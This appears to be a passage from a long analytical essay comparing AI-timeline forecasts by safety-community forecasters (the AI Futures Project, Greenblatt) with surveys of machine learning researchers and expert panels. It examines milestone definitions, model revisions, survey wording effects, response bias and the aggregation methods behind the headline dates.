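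Karnofsky gave one of the later dates. In 2021 he put the chance of TAI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He relied heavily on Cotra's report, but his median was ten years later than hers and matched the date machine learning researchers then gave for HLMI.

Selective quotation can therefore easily make the safety community of 2020 look prescient or complacent. Quoting only Kokotajlo leaves out the participants with medians in the 2050s, while quoting only Cotra and Karnofsky leaves out the people who told them at the time that their dates were too late. People also tend to quote whoever looks best now. If AI progress had stalled in 2022, they would probably be citing Karnofsky's 2060 as the sensible forecast and would have forgotten the thread's early dates.

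### The AI Futures Project and its milestones

Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research during 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for this "intelligence explosion" moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. Some of his co-authors had medians in the early 2030s. Many readers nevertheless took the title for the authors' median forecast.

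Since then the project has regularly published its revisions, for several milestones:

- An **Automated Coder** (AC) is an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. The "superhuman coder" of the project's earlier forecasts is similar but somewhat more capable.
- A **Superhuman AI Researcher** (SAR) can also choose research directions and interpret experiments. A company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI.
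- A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** (TED-AI) can match or outdo the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of intellectual work.

All of these are easier to reach than HLMI, which includes physical work, and unlike TAI, they don't require a change in economic growth. A forecaster who expects a SAR in 2027 doesn't necessarily disagree with a survey respondent who expects HLMI in 2047.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
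|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Human-level AGI | October 2034 | none found |
| 2021 | Human-level AGI | 2030 | none found |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | AC | late 2029 | early to mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

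Eli Lifland, the project's other main forecaster, has a strong record in forecasting competitions. In August 2026 both men also gave slightly earlier AC medians than they had in April. Comparing rows in the table doesn't show this change, because the August and November rows are for the harder SAR milestone.

### Why the dates moved later, then earlier

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind *AI 2027* with one that predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. In the new model, partly automated AI research speeds up progress less than the team had previously thought. The team said that improving the model had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had. Kokotajlo still felt that full automation of coding was less than five years away, but mostly deferred to the model.

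With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a median of late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes the team might have missed and possible shortages of training data. He had made the same kind of adjustment before, preferring 2030 to the *AI 2027* model's date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder. His range ran from a 10% chance by mid-2027 to a 90% chance by 2085.

Four months later, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their AC medians earlier by about a year and a half. The main evidence in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) was METR's measurements of AI systems' "time horizons". A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland settled on 4.5.

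Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an AC would need, from three years to one, after Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. On a simple exponential trend, a threefold reduction removes log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. A large part of his revision therefore came from a judgement about what the milestone requires, which benchmarks cannot measure.

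By August 2026 the team had become less comfortable relying on time horizons, because nobody knew which horizon corresponds to an AC. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers. If uplift minus one grows exponentially, the calculation is:

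months until an AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

The AI Futures Project lists Kokotajlo's estimates as a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the AC milestone. This gives 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months, or about May 2028. He treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound on current uplift, based on a METR study whose results METR itself considered too low. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030. Keeping the current uplift at 2 but doubling every 3.5 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, moves it to November 2027.

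All three methods gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people chose the inputs for every method. They said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing, except that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output. The third author, Brendan Halstead, thought the full model understated the uncertainty and lowered its probability of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

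In the August update, the team also specified that all its forecasts would from then on assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The team had never settled whether its earlier forecasts allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down, and some authors had assumed that nobody would. The new condition will make the dates harder to score, because if companies pause for a year and the milestone comes late, the forecasters can fairly say that their condition was not met.

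### The November 2026 update

The largest revision came less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected a SAR in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Lifland's median for a SAR had been about 2030, and in December 2025 he had given only a 10% chance that even the easier AC milestone would arrive by mid-2027.

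The main reason was a report by METR on AI research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7 times (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). This is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on other inputs, such as computing power for experiments. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November.

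The team then tried several ways of turning the report into a date. Extending the recent improvement in AI systems' research judgement in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of uplift gave mid-2028. The team also kept only the runs of its existing model in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. The median date in these runs was February 2027, and it was later when the runs also had to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

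The February date deserves the least weight. The full model gave such a low chance to what METR reported that it may be wrong in ways that discarding most of its runs cannot fix, and its authors were still trying to work out where it had gone wrong. The other dates are more robust because they don't depend on the full model, but nearly all of them rely on data about one company.

Outsiders can't check much of that data. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company redacted the most important evidence before publication. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company did this to protect information that competitors could use. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

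Evidence from other companies supports longer timelines. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that AI does much worse on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google than on benchmarks. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than in *AI 2027* or in extrapolations of METR's trend. Naam used little Anthropic data because the company had not released comparable figures, so he and METR could both be right about the companies they studied. But if AI can't yet handle long, messy projects at OpenAI, there is reason to doubt that any company will replace all its researchers with AI in 2027.

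Some people who also expected AI soon thought the revision went too far. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thought forecasters should have revised their dates months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described a faster pace of development. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. If he is right, part of November's jump was a delayed response to earlier news. The forecasters could reasonably reply that a company's claims about its own progress deserve less trust than an outside investigation.

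### Greenblatt's forecasts

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has also revised his dates in both directions. During 2025, his median for full automation of AI research moved from about 2032 to about 2034. He had thought AI might improve much faster that year than it did, and GPT-5 brought no sudden jump. Full automation is a harder milestone than the tenfold boost to research labour that Cotra used when she compared her dates with his.

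In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt later raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. AI systems had become much better at very large programming tasks whose results a computer can easily check. He expected that by the end of 2026 they would complete half of such tasks, even when they would take a person years. He limited this forecast to tasks that need few new ideas, so his probability for automating research rose much less than his expectations for programming.

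These numbers are less settled than they look. In comments on *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), someone who appears to be Greenblatt first placed his coding median near Kokotajlo's, then said after more careful thought that he was close to Lifland on both AC and TED-AI. He added that his views clearly weren't very stable. If more thought can move a median by a year or more, a one-year change between two reports should not count for much.

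### Shared opinions and missing forecasters

These forecasters publish their reasons, so readers can tell whether a forecast changed because of new evidence or a new forecasting model. In 2025, Kokotajlo moved his AC date later, mainly because he changed his model. In April 2026, he moved it earlier, mainly because AI systems had improved faster than he expected. Readers cannot separate these causes when a survey reports only two medians.

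Nobody has a list of safety-affiliated forecasters from which to draw a sample. People choose whether to publish a date, and those who expect AI soon have more reason to, since they think the warning is urgent. The group also changes over time. Halstead published his first set of forecasts in August 2026, while Kokotajlo is the only participant in the 2020 thread who also has forecasts in the AI Futures Project's updates. The difference between the thread's 2047 and the project's 2027 therefore reflects different people and a different milestone, as well as changes of mind.

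The forecasters also influence one another. Kokotajlo chose his five-month doubling time for coding uplift partly by deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly than the surveys suggested. Cotra also deferred heavily to Greenblatt in 2025. Mother Jones describes the community as a small world and mentions that Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who also gave urgent warnings in November 2026. When several of these people shorten their timelines within days of the same METR report, their updates add little evidence beyond the report.

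## Surveys of published machine learning researchers, 2016 to 2024

Surveys of machine learning researchers invite people who have published at particular conferences, so the organisers know how many they invited and can check whether those who replied differ from those who didn't. The questions also stay nearly the same from one survey to the next, whereas the safety community's forecasters have often changed milestones. But respondents give almost no reasons for the dates they forecast.

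### Who received the invitations

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times. The AI Impacts website lists the number of respondents in each round:

| Round | Who received invitations | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Recent authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences | 352 |
| June–August 2022 | A random half of the 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 |
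| October 2023 | 2022 authors at NeurIPS, ICML and four other venues | 2,778 |
| December 2024 | 2023 authors at the same six venues | 1,580 |

In 2023, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 researchers and found email addresses for 20,066. After 1,607 messages bounced, 15% of the remaining researchers responded. A trial on a tenth of the list had shown that people were much more likely to reply if they received $50, so the team offered it to everyone. The questionnaire took about 16 minutes.

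To keep the survey short, the team showed each person only some of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 about full automation of labor (FAOL). In 2016 the figures were 259 and 97, so the early FAOL dates are particularly uncertain.

The 2024 round had a lower response rate. Portfolio reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, or about 10%. The team then removed nearly a quarter of the replies because they came from people invited by mistake, which left 1,580. If the address list contained a similar share of mistakes, the response rate among the intended group was still about 10%.

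Another team, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, ran the survey closest in time to Cotra's report. They surveyed machine learning researchers in late 2019 and published the forecasts in 2022. Their combined forecast for human-level machine intelligence was about 2060, almost the same as the ESPAI dates before and after it. This supports the view that researchers' expectations changed little between 2016 and 2022, but the results aren't exactly comparable because, as AI Impacts points out, the team reworded or altered many of the 2016 questions.

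The 2019 survey also shows that researchers can become more interested in AI safety without expecting advanced AI sooner. According to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an earlier paper from the same survey, 68% of respondents wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, up from 47% in 2016. Forecasts of when human-level machines would arrive hardly changed over those three years.

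### How three numbers become a date

ESPAI respondents give three pairs of years and probabilities for a milestone. Half of them see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and, for each, give the number of years in which the milestone has that chance of being reached. The other half see three periods (10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI) and give the probability of reaching the milestone within each.

Suppose that in October 2023 a researcher called Clara gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 3 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 65. Grace and colleagues turn answers like these into a gamma curve, which rises from zero today towards 100% in the distant future. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches over time. In Clara's case, one of the simplest gamma curves fits very well:

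chance within t years = 1 − 2^(−t/20)

This gives a 9.9% chance at 3 years, 50% at 20 years and 89.5% at 65 years. It also gives probabilities for years Clara did not mention, such as 29% by 2033 and 75% by 2063.

The team then averages everyone's curves:

combined chance by year t = sum of all respondents' chances by year t ÷ number of respondents

The survey's median date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. In a simplified example, the only respondents are Clara, David and Elena. David's and Elena's curves have the same shape as Clara's but reach 50% after 10 years and 100 years, respectively. After 23 years, David's curve is at 80%, Clara's at 55% and Elena's at 15%. The average is 50%, so the survey's median date would be 2046. Averaging the three respondents' own median dates would instead give 2066, because Elena's is so much later than the other two.

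Averaging the curves therefore limits the effect of extreme answers. If Elena had answered "never", the combined date would be 2052. Grace and colleagues replaced answers such as "never" with 100 million years and found that the exact number made no difference.

The method is less good at representing the views of people who think a milestone might never arrive. A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it cannot represent a one in five chance that HLMI never happens. Cotra's model could represent such a chance through the 10% she held in reserve.

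The combined date can also differ a lot from the typical respondent's date. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answer in the 2016 survey for an even chance of FAOL was 100 years, or 2116. The average of the curves reached 50% only in 2138. Some of this difference probably comes from the wording, since the 100-year figure seems to cover only people who answered in years. The combined FAOL date moved from 2138 in the 2016 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey, but comparing the 2023 date with the 2016 median answer, also 2116, would wrongly suggest that opinion had not changed.

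Tom Adamczewski examined these choices in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a report AI Impacts published in December 2024. A post on the AI Impacts blog presented the reanalysis with new charts and open-source code. The reanalysis mainly allows outsiders to test how far the 2023 results depend on the method, for example by fitting another kind of curve or taking a median instead of an average. It uses the same survey responses, and Portfolio's account of the 2024 round still gives the original headline date of 2047 for HLMI in the 2023 survey.

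### The dates in each round

The 2016 to 2023 dates below come from Grace and colleagues, who recalculated the earlier rounds, and the 2024 dates come from Portfolio.

| Round | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 (originally 2059) | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The two HLMI dates for 2022 come from the same answers. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported an even chance of HLMI within 37 years, or by 2059. While preparing the 2023 results, the team made small changes to its code and improved how it removed faulty answers, which moved the date to 2060. Portfolio still uses 2059. The forecast date therefore moved 12 or 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, depending on which 2022 date is used.

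Grace also wrote in 2022 that the timeline had shortened by about eight years since 2016. She was counting the years remaining, which had fallen from 45 to 37. The forecast date had moved earlier by only two years, which the recalculation reduced to one.

By October 2023, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and researchers' expectations had changed much more. The new venues are unlikely to be the reason, because Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held opinions very similar to those of the whole sample. They also compared the 2022 and 2023 respondents who had answered in years, giving less weight to extreme answers. The HLMI date was about 12 years earlier in 2023, with a confidence interval of roughly 8 to 17 years, so chance is very unlikely to explain the change.

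Expectations for particular tasks changed far less. Both rounds included 32 of the same tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a best-selling novel. Respondents' expected dates for these tasks were on average only one year earlier in 2023 than in 2022, and the dates for 11 of the 32 were later. This doesn't necessarily contradict the HLMI result. Respondents expected most of the tasks within ten years, so those dates could not have moved 13 years earlier, as the HLMI date did.

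The answers about occupations suggest that respondents had changed their minds much more about automating AI research than about automating truck driving. Among people who answered in years, the date for automating the work of an AI researcher moved about 22 years earlier, while the date for surgeons moved by about six years and the date for truck drivers hardly moved. The estimate for AI researchers is rough, with a confidence interval of 9 to 35 years.

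Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the date by which respondents expected an even chance of HLMI moved much earlier, but the date for a 10% chance moved slightly later. The combined answers gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025 in the 2016 survey, by 2029 in the 2022 survey and by 2027 in the 2023 survey.

By the 2024 round, the HLMI median had moved another five years in 14 months. Each round surveys a new set of people, so the results show how the group's combined opinion changed but not how many researchers changed their minds.

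### Asking for years or for probabilities

If Clara had seen the other version of the question, she should have given HLMI a 29% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 75% within 40, the values on her curve. A consistent person would give the same forecast either way, but survey respondents as a group do not. In 2023, people who answered in years reached an even chance of HLMI after 17 years, in 2040, while those who answered in probabilities reached it after 34 years, in 2057.

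Grace and colleagues gave the two versions equal weight because they did not know which was more accurate. The well-known date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between two groups' forecasts, which were 17 years apart. Respondents were randomly assigned to a version, so the difference must come almost entirely from the wording.

One possible reason is that people are reluctant to give a high probability to an event in a specific, fairly near year. The even-odds date can then depend heavily on the fitted curve. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 40% within 40. A gamma curve would put the even-odds date roughly 50 years away, although the respondent gave no probability for any period longer than 40 years. A respondent who answers in years has to name the even-odds date directly.

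The HLMI question has a 40-year limit, while the other timeline questions ask about 50 years. The organisers say the difference began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and they have kept the 40-year limit so that new results remain comparable with old ones.

This wording effect makes the forecast date much less certain than the direction in which it moved. A reader has little basis for preferring 2047 to 2040 or 2057. But every round has used both wordings, so the effect should roughly cancel out in comparisons between rounds. Researchers clearly came to expect HLMI sooner, since even the later 2023 result, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 result of 37 years.

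Answers about human extinction vary less with wording than answers about timelines. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that respondents answered two questions about outcomes similar to extinction, drawn from four different wordings. In 2023, the median was 5% for three of the wordings and 10% for the fourth, whereas the wording of a timeline question can move the date by decades. This suggests that the timeline questions are unusually sensitive to wording, but it does not make the extinction estimates accurate.

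### Asking about tasks or occupations

The difference between HLMI and FAOL is even larger, at 56 years in the 2024 survey. Most of this gap probably reflects how respondents understood the questions. Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations without choosing between them.

Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents to the FAOL question may be allowing for wars, economic collapse or a ban on AI research. But this would explain the whole gap only if they expected a disruption serious enough to delay automation by half a century or more.

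Another suggestion is that people think of physical work when they consider occupations, but not when they consider tasks. Other answers in the 2023 survey count against this. Respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to wire a new house within 17 years, long before 2116. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences, healthcare, management and the arts. Some may have named their own profession, but few seem to have been thinking mainly of physical work.

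A more likely possibility is that some respondents answered a question about adoption rather than feasibility. The survey's instructions are to consider whether machines could do the work, but the word "occupation" may make respondents think of licences, employers and patients who want a human doctor. These could delay automation for decades after it becomes feasible.

The occupations that FAOL respondents consider first may also affect their forecasts. Someone who has just said that a judge's job will take 80 years to automate cannot sensibly say that every job will be automatable in 30. HLMI respondents have made no such commitment. It is hard to say which group gives the better forecast, because thinking about hard cases could correct a careless first answer, but one strange example could also distort the answers that follow.

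Another problem with the FAOL date is that it relies on extrapolation. People who answer in probabilities consider periods of up to 50 years, which in 2023 ended in 2073, but the combined median was 2116. The curves therefore had to extend these answers more than four decades beyond the last year they covered. Small changes in the probabilities could move the final date a long way, which may help explain why it went from 2138 to 2164 and then to 2116.

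For these reasons, and because it has more than twice as many answers, HLMI is the better measure of how researchers' expectations have changed. But using HLMI alone makes researchers seem to expect full automation sooner than their answers as a whole suggest. Grace acknowledged in 2022 that her headline date was biased because it left out the FAOL answers. Averaging the two sets of curves from 2024 would give a date somewhere between 2042 and 2098.

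The surveys also asked respondents to suppose that HLMI exists and estimate the chance that global technological progress would then increase dramatically. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance within two years and an 80% chance within 30. These answers suggest that many researchers would expect the economic transformation in Cotra's definition of transformative AI to come years after HLMI. The questions don't cover Karnofsky's route, in which progress could speed up before HLMI.

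### Low response and possible bias

In 2023, 85% of the researchers who received an invitation did not take part. Grace and colleagues reply that this is normal. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% but suggested a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. This is a good defence of how they ran the survey, but a sample with a normal response rate can still be unrepresentative.

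The team therefore looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People who worked in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person on the list. The figure was 69% for researchers with at least 1,000 citations, 66% for women and 84% for people in Asia.

These differences matter only if the people who did not respond expect different dates. The team found that most of the characteristics it checked had little connection with beliefs about HLMI. The main exception was region: researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. The effect on the combined date is probably small. If these researchers made up 40% of the list and responded 84% as often as average, they would make up about 34% of respondents, and correcting for this would move the date by less than a year.

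Public information does not reveal whether people with strong opinions about the future of AI were more likely to respond. To reduce this risk, the team said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress". But the invitations linked to earlier ESPAI rounds, which had received a lot of publicity, so some recipients knew what to expect. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, though people who had thought about it quite a lot, but less than "a great deal", could still have been overrepresented.

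AI Impacts' links with the safety community are another reason for caution. Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 survey, and Grace and colleagues thank Cotra and Kokotajlo for their help. Organisers who wanted to make AI seem close or dangerous could choose suggestive questions or publicise the most alarming answers.

Several features of the survey made it harder to bias the results. Grace and colleagues registered their plan of analysis before collecting the answers, and published the answers afterwards. They kept nearly all the questions from 2016, so they could not have written them to produce a large drop in the 2023 forecasts. They had more freedom over which result to emphasise. A team that led with the forecast for full automation of labour (FAOL) in 2023 could have announced that researchers did not expect it until the next century.

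Public criticism has often focused more on the surveys' answers about risk than on their forecast dates. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* appeared after headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. A separate survey, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, found that 3% of researchers were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, while 11% were most worried about malicious use and 9% about misinformation.

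Comparing these results with AI Impacts' gives little reason to think that AI Impacts reached an unusually fearful group, because the questions were different. Someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Among AI Impacts' respondents, 86% also said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

The fall in the response rate to 10% makes this question more important for the 2024 round. According to Portfolio, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%. Researchers may have become more worried, or worried researchers may have become more likely to respond. If the second is true and worried researchers also expect AI sooner, part of the five-year change in the HLMI date comes from who took part.

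The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean answer to the same question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Because people tend to choose round numbers, the median can jump this much when the share of respondents giving at least 10% passes one half. That share was between 41% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording, and 51% in 2024. A small change in opinion could therefore explain the doubling, with no change in who responded.

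The greatest weakness in the 2024 sample is probably the shortage of people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the six venues. The comparison of respondents with non-respondents cannot reveal this shortage, because it covers only people on the list. Company researchers can see unreleased systems, so they may have good reasons to expect different dates. They also have financial and personal reasons to believe that their work will succeed, so adding them would not necessarily make the forecast more accurate.

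### Since December 2024

The results of the 2024 round came out in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers answered. They are still the newest from a large survey in this series, but they don't cover researchers' reactions to the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. A safety forecaster who gave a date in late 2026 therefore had nearly two more years of evidence than the researchers whose answers produced the 2042 date.

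The Cybernews poll of October 2026 is more recent but much weaker evidence. It had only 103 respondents, who could qualify by contributing to a preprint, which may not have been peer reviewed. Playtech reports that 24.3% expected AGI within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Together with the 22.3% who thought AGI already existed, they make up 66% of respondents. Some or all of this optimism may come from the poll's definition of AGI, which is easier to meet than that of HLMI, so a researcher could expect this kind of AGI in 2028 and HLMI in 2042.

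In the same poll, 52.4% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, at least 18% must have given both answers. Unless they misunderstood a question, most of these people presumably expect the breakthrough to come very soon.

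## Studies that put one question to several groups

The studies below asked several groups the same question, so wording can't explain the gaps between their answers, as it might for the gap between Cotra and the surveyed researchers. Differences in who chose to reply could still explain them. None of the groups exactly matches the AI safety community.

### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom asked four groups by what year they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist. Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...", which is much easier to meet than the definition AI Impacts later used.

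| Group | Replies | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Attendees of two conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
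| Everyone | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The years are group medians. The AGI attendees' date for a 50% chance was ten years earlier than the most-cited authors', but their dates were only two years earlier for a 10% chance and five years earlier for a 90% chance. The AGI attendees supplied 42% of the replies, so they strongly influenced the overall 50% median of 2040. The other three groups all had 50% medians between 2048 and 2050.

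Those attendees are the surveyed group closest to a safety community, since Müller and Bostrom organised one of the two conferences, on the impacts and risks of AGI, and hosted the other. But only seven of the 111 people invited to take the survey had come solely for the conference on risks. Most did technical work and wanted AI research to return to the goal of general intelligence, so their early date may reflect optimism about building AGI more than fear of it.

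In the other groups too, concern about catastrophe was only loosely related to early dates. The philosophy conference's attendees gave an average chance of 18% that HLMI would end in an existential catastrophe, compared with 8% among the most-cited authors, yet their median date for HLMI was only two years earlier. The groups disagreed more about what would follow HLMI than about when it would arrive. The median estimate of the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI was 90% among AGI attendees and 50% among the most-cited authors.

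People who thought the subject misguided may have declined to answer. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom tried to check for this bias by pressing 28 people who had not replied. Three then answered, and the two most-cited authors among them expected HLMI earlier than their group's median. The other 25 still did not answer, so the result is reassuring only about people who can be persuaded to respond.

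An earlier poll is another reason not to make too much of the ten-year gap between the AGI attendees and the most-cited authors. In 2011 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom asked 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence when human-level machine intelligence would arrive, and the median answer was 2050. The AGI attendees of December 2012 gave 2040 for a similar milestone, so two conferences that drew on similar circles also differed by ten years.

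### Worried experts and sceptical forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, later chose 22 participants because they disagreed about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. The worried group consisted entirely of specialists, and the sceptical group mainly of superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The worried group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%.

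It is tempting to treat the sceptics as people who expect advanced AI much later. The size of the gap makes that unlikely to be the main reason. A forecast of catastrophe by 2100 combines two judgements:

chance of catastrophe = chance that advanced AI arrives in time × chance that it then causes a catastrophe

If the worried group was certain that advanced AI would arrive in time, and the sceptics agreed with them about how dangerous it would be, then the sceptics must have given its arrival a chance of only 0.6% (0.12% divided by 20%). Superforecasters in a later study by the institute gave about an 80% chance to a demanding form of AGI before 2100. They were not necessarily the same people, but such a large difference suggests the two groups disagreed mostly about what AI would do once it existed.

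Timing may still matter in another way, because some of the sceptics may have expected the dangerous period to start late or last a long time. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024), which draws on an interview with the institute's Ezra Karger, reports that even some sceptics saw a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years.

The study also can't show how much worried people and sceptics differ in general, because the organisers picked participants who disagreed. One group was made up of specialists and the other mostly of generalists, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from expertise.

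### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a better source for dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports monthly surveys of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The experts explained their answers in writing and spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, nearly three times as long as AI Impacts' 2023 questionnaire took.

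In the round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast AGI under an unusually precise definition. A commercial system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Respondents gave the chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the year they expected this to happen if it did.

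Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median chance of 80% for both experts and superforecasters. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both years leave out the possibility that AGI does not arrive this century, so they look earlier than an ordinary median date would. The experts' answers can be converted roughly:

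chance by year t = chance before 2100 × chance by year t if it happens before 2100

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

Drawing a straight line between the last two rows gives a 50% chance by about 2057. This is approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. But 2057 is the fairer figure to compare with Cotra's 2050, since her probabilities also allowed for TAI never arriving.

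The experts' date is surprisingly late. More than a year earlier, AI Impacts' respondents had given 2042 for HLMI, even though HLMI includes physical work and has to be cheaper than human labour. LEAP's standard is probably easier to meet overall, although it compares machines with the best tenth of professionals.

Part of the difference may come from how answers are combined, because LEAP reports the median forecast while AI Impacts averages respondents' probability curves. The condition that most panellists must agree probably matters too, since a respondent who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will argue about it for five years should answer 2045.

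Questions about what a panel will believe have already caused confusion. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that the question had actually asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress in 2030. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still answer 23%, because they expect that share of the panel to choose "rapid". According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it revised its report after the criticism. The AGI question asks for a probability, so it avoids this mistake, but its dates still depend partly on how readily experts will accept that AGI has arrived.

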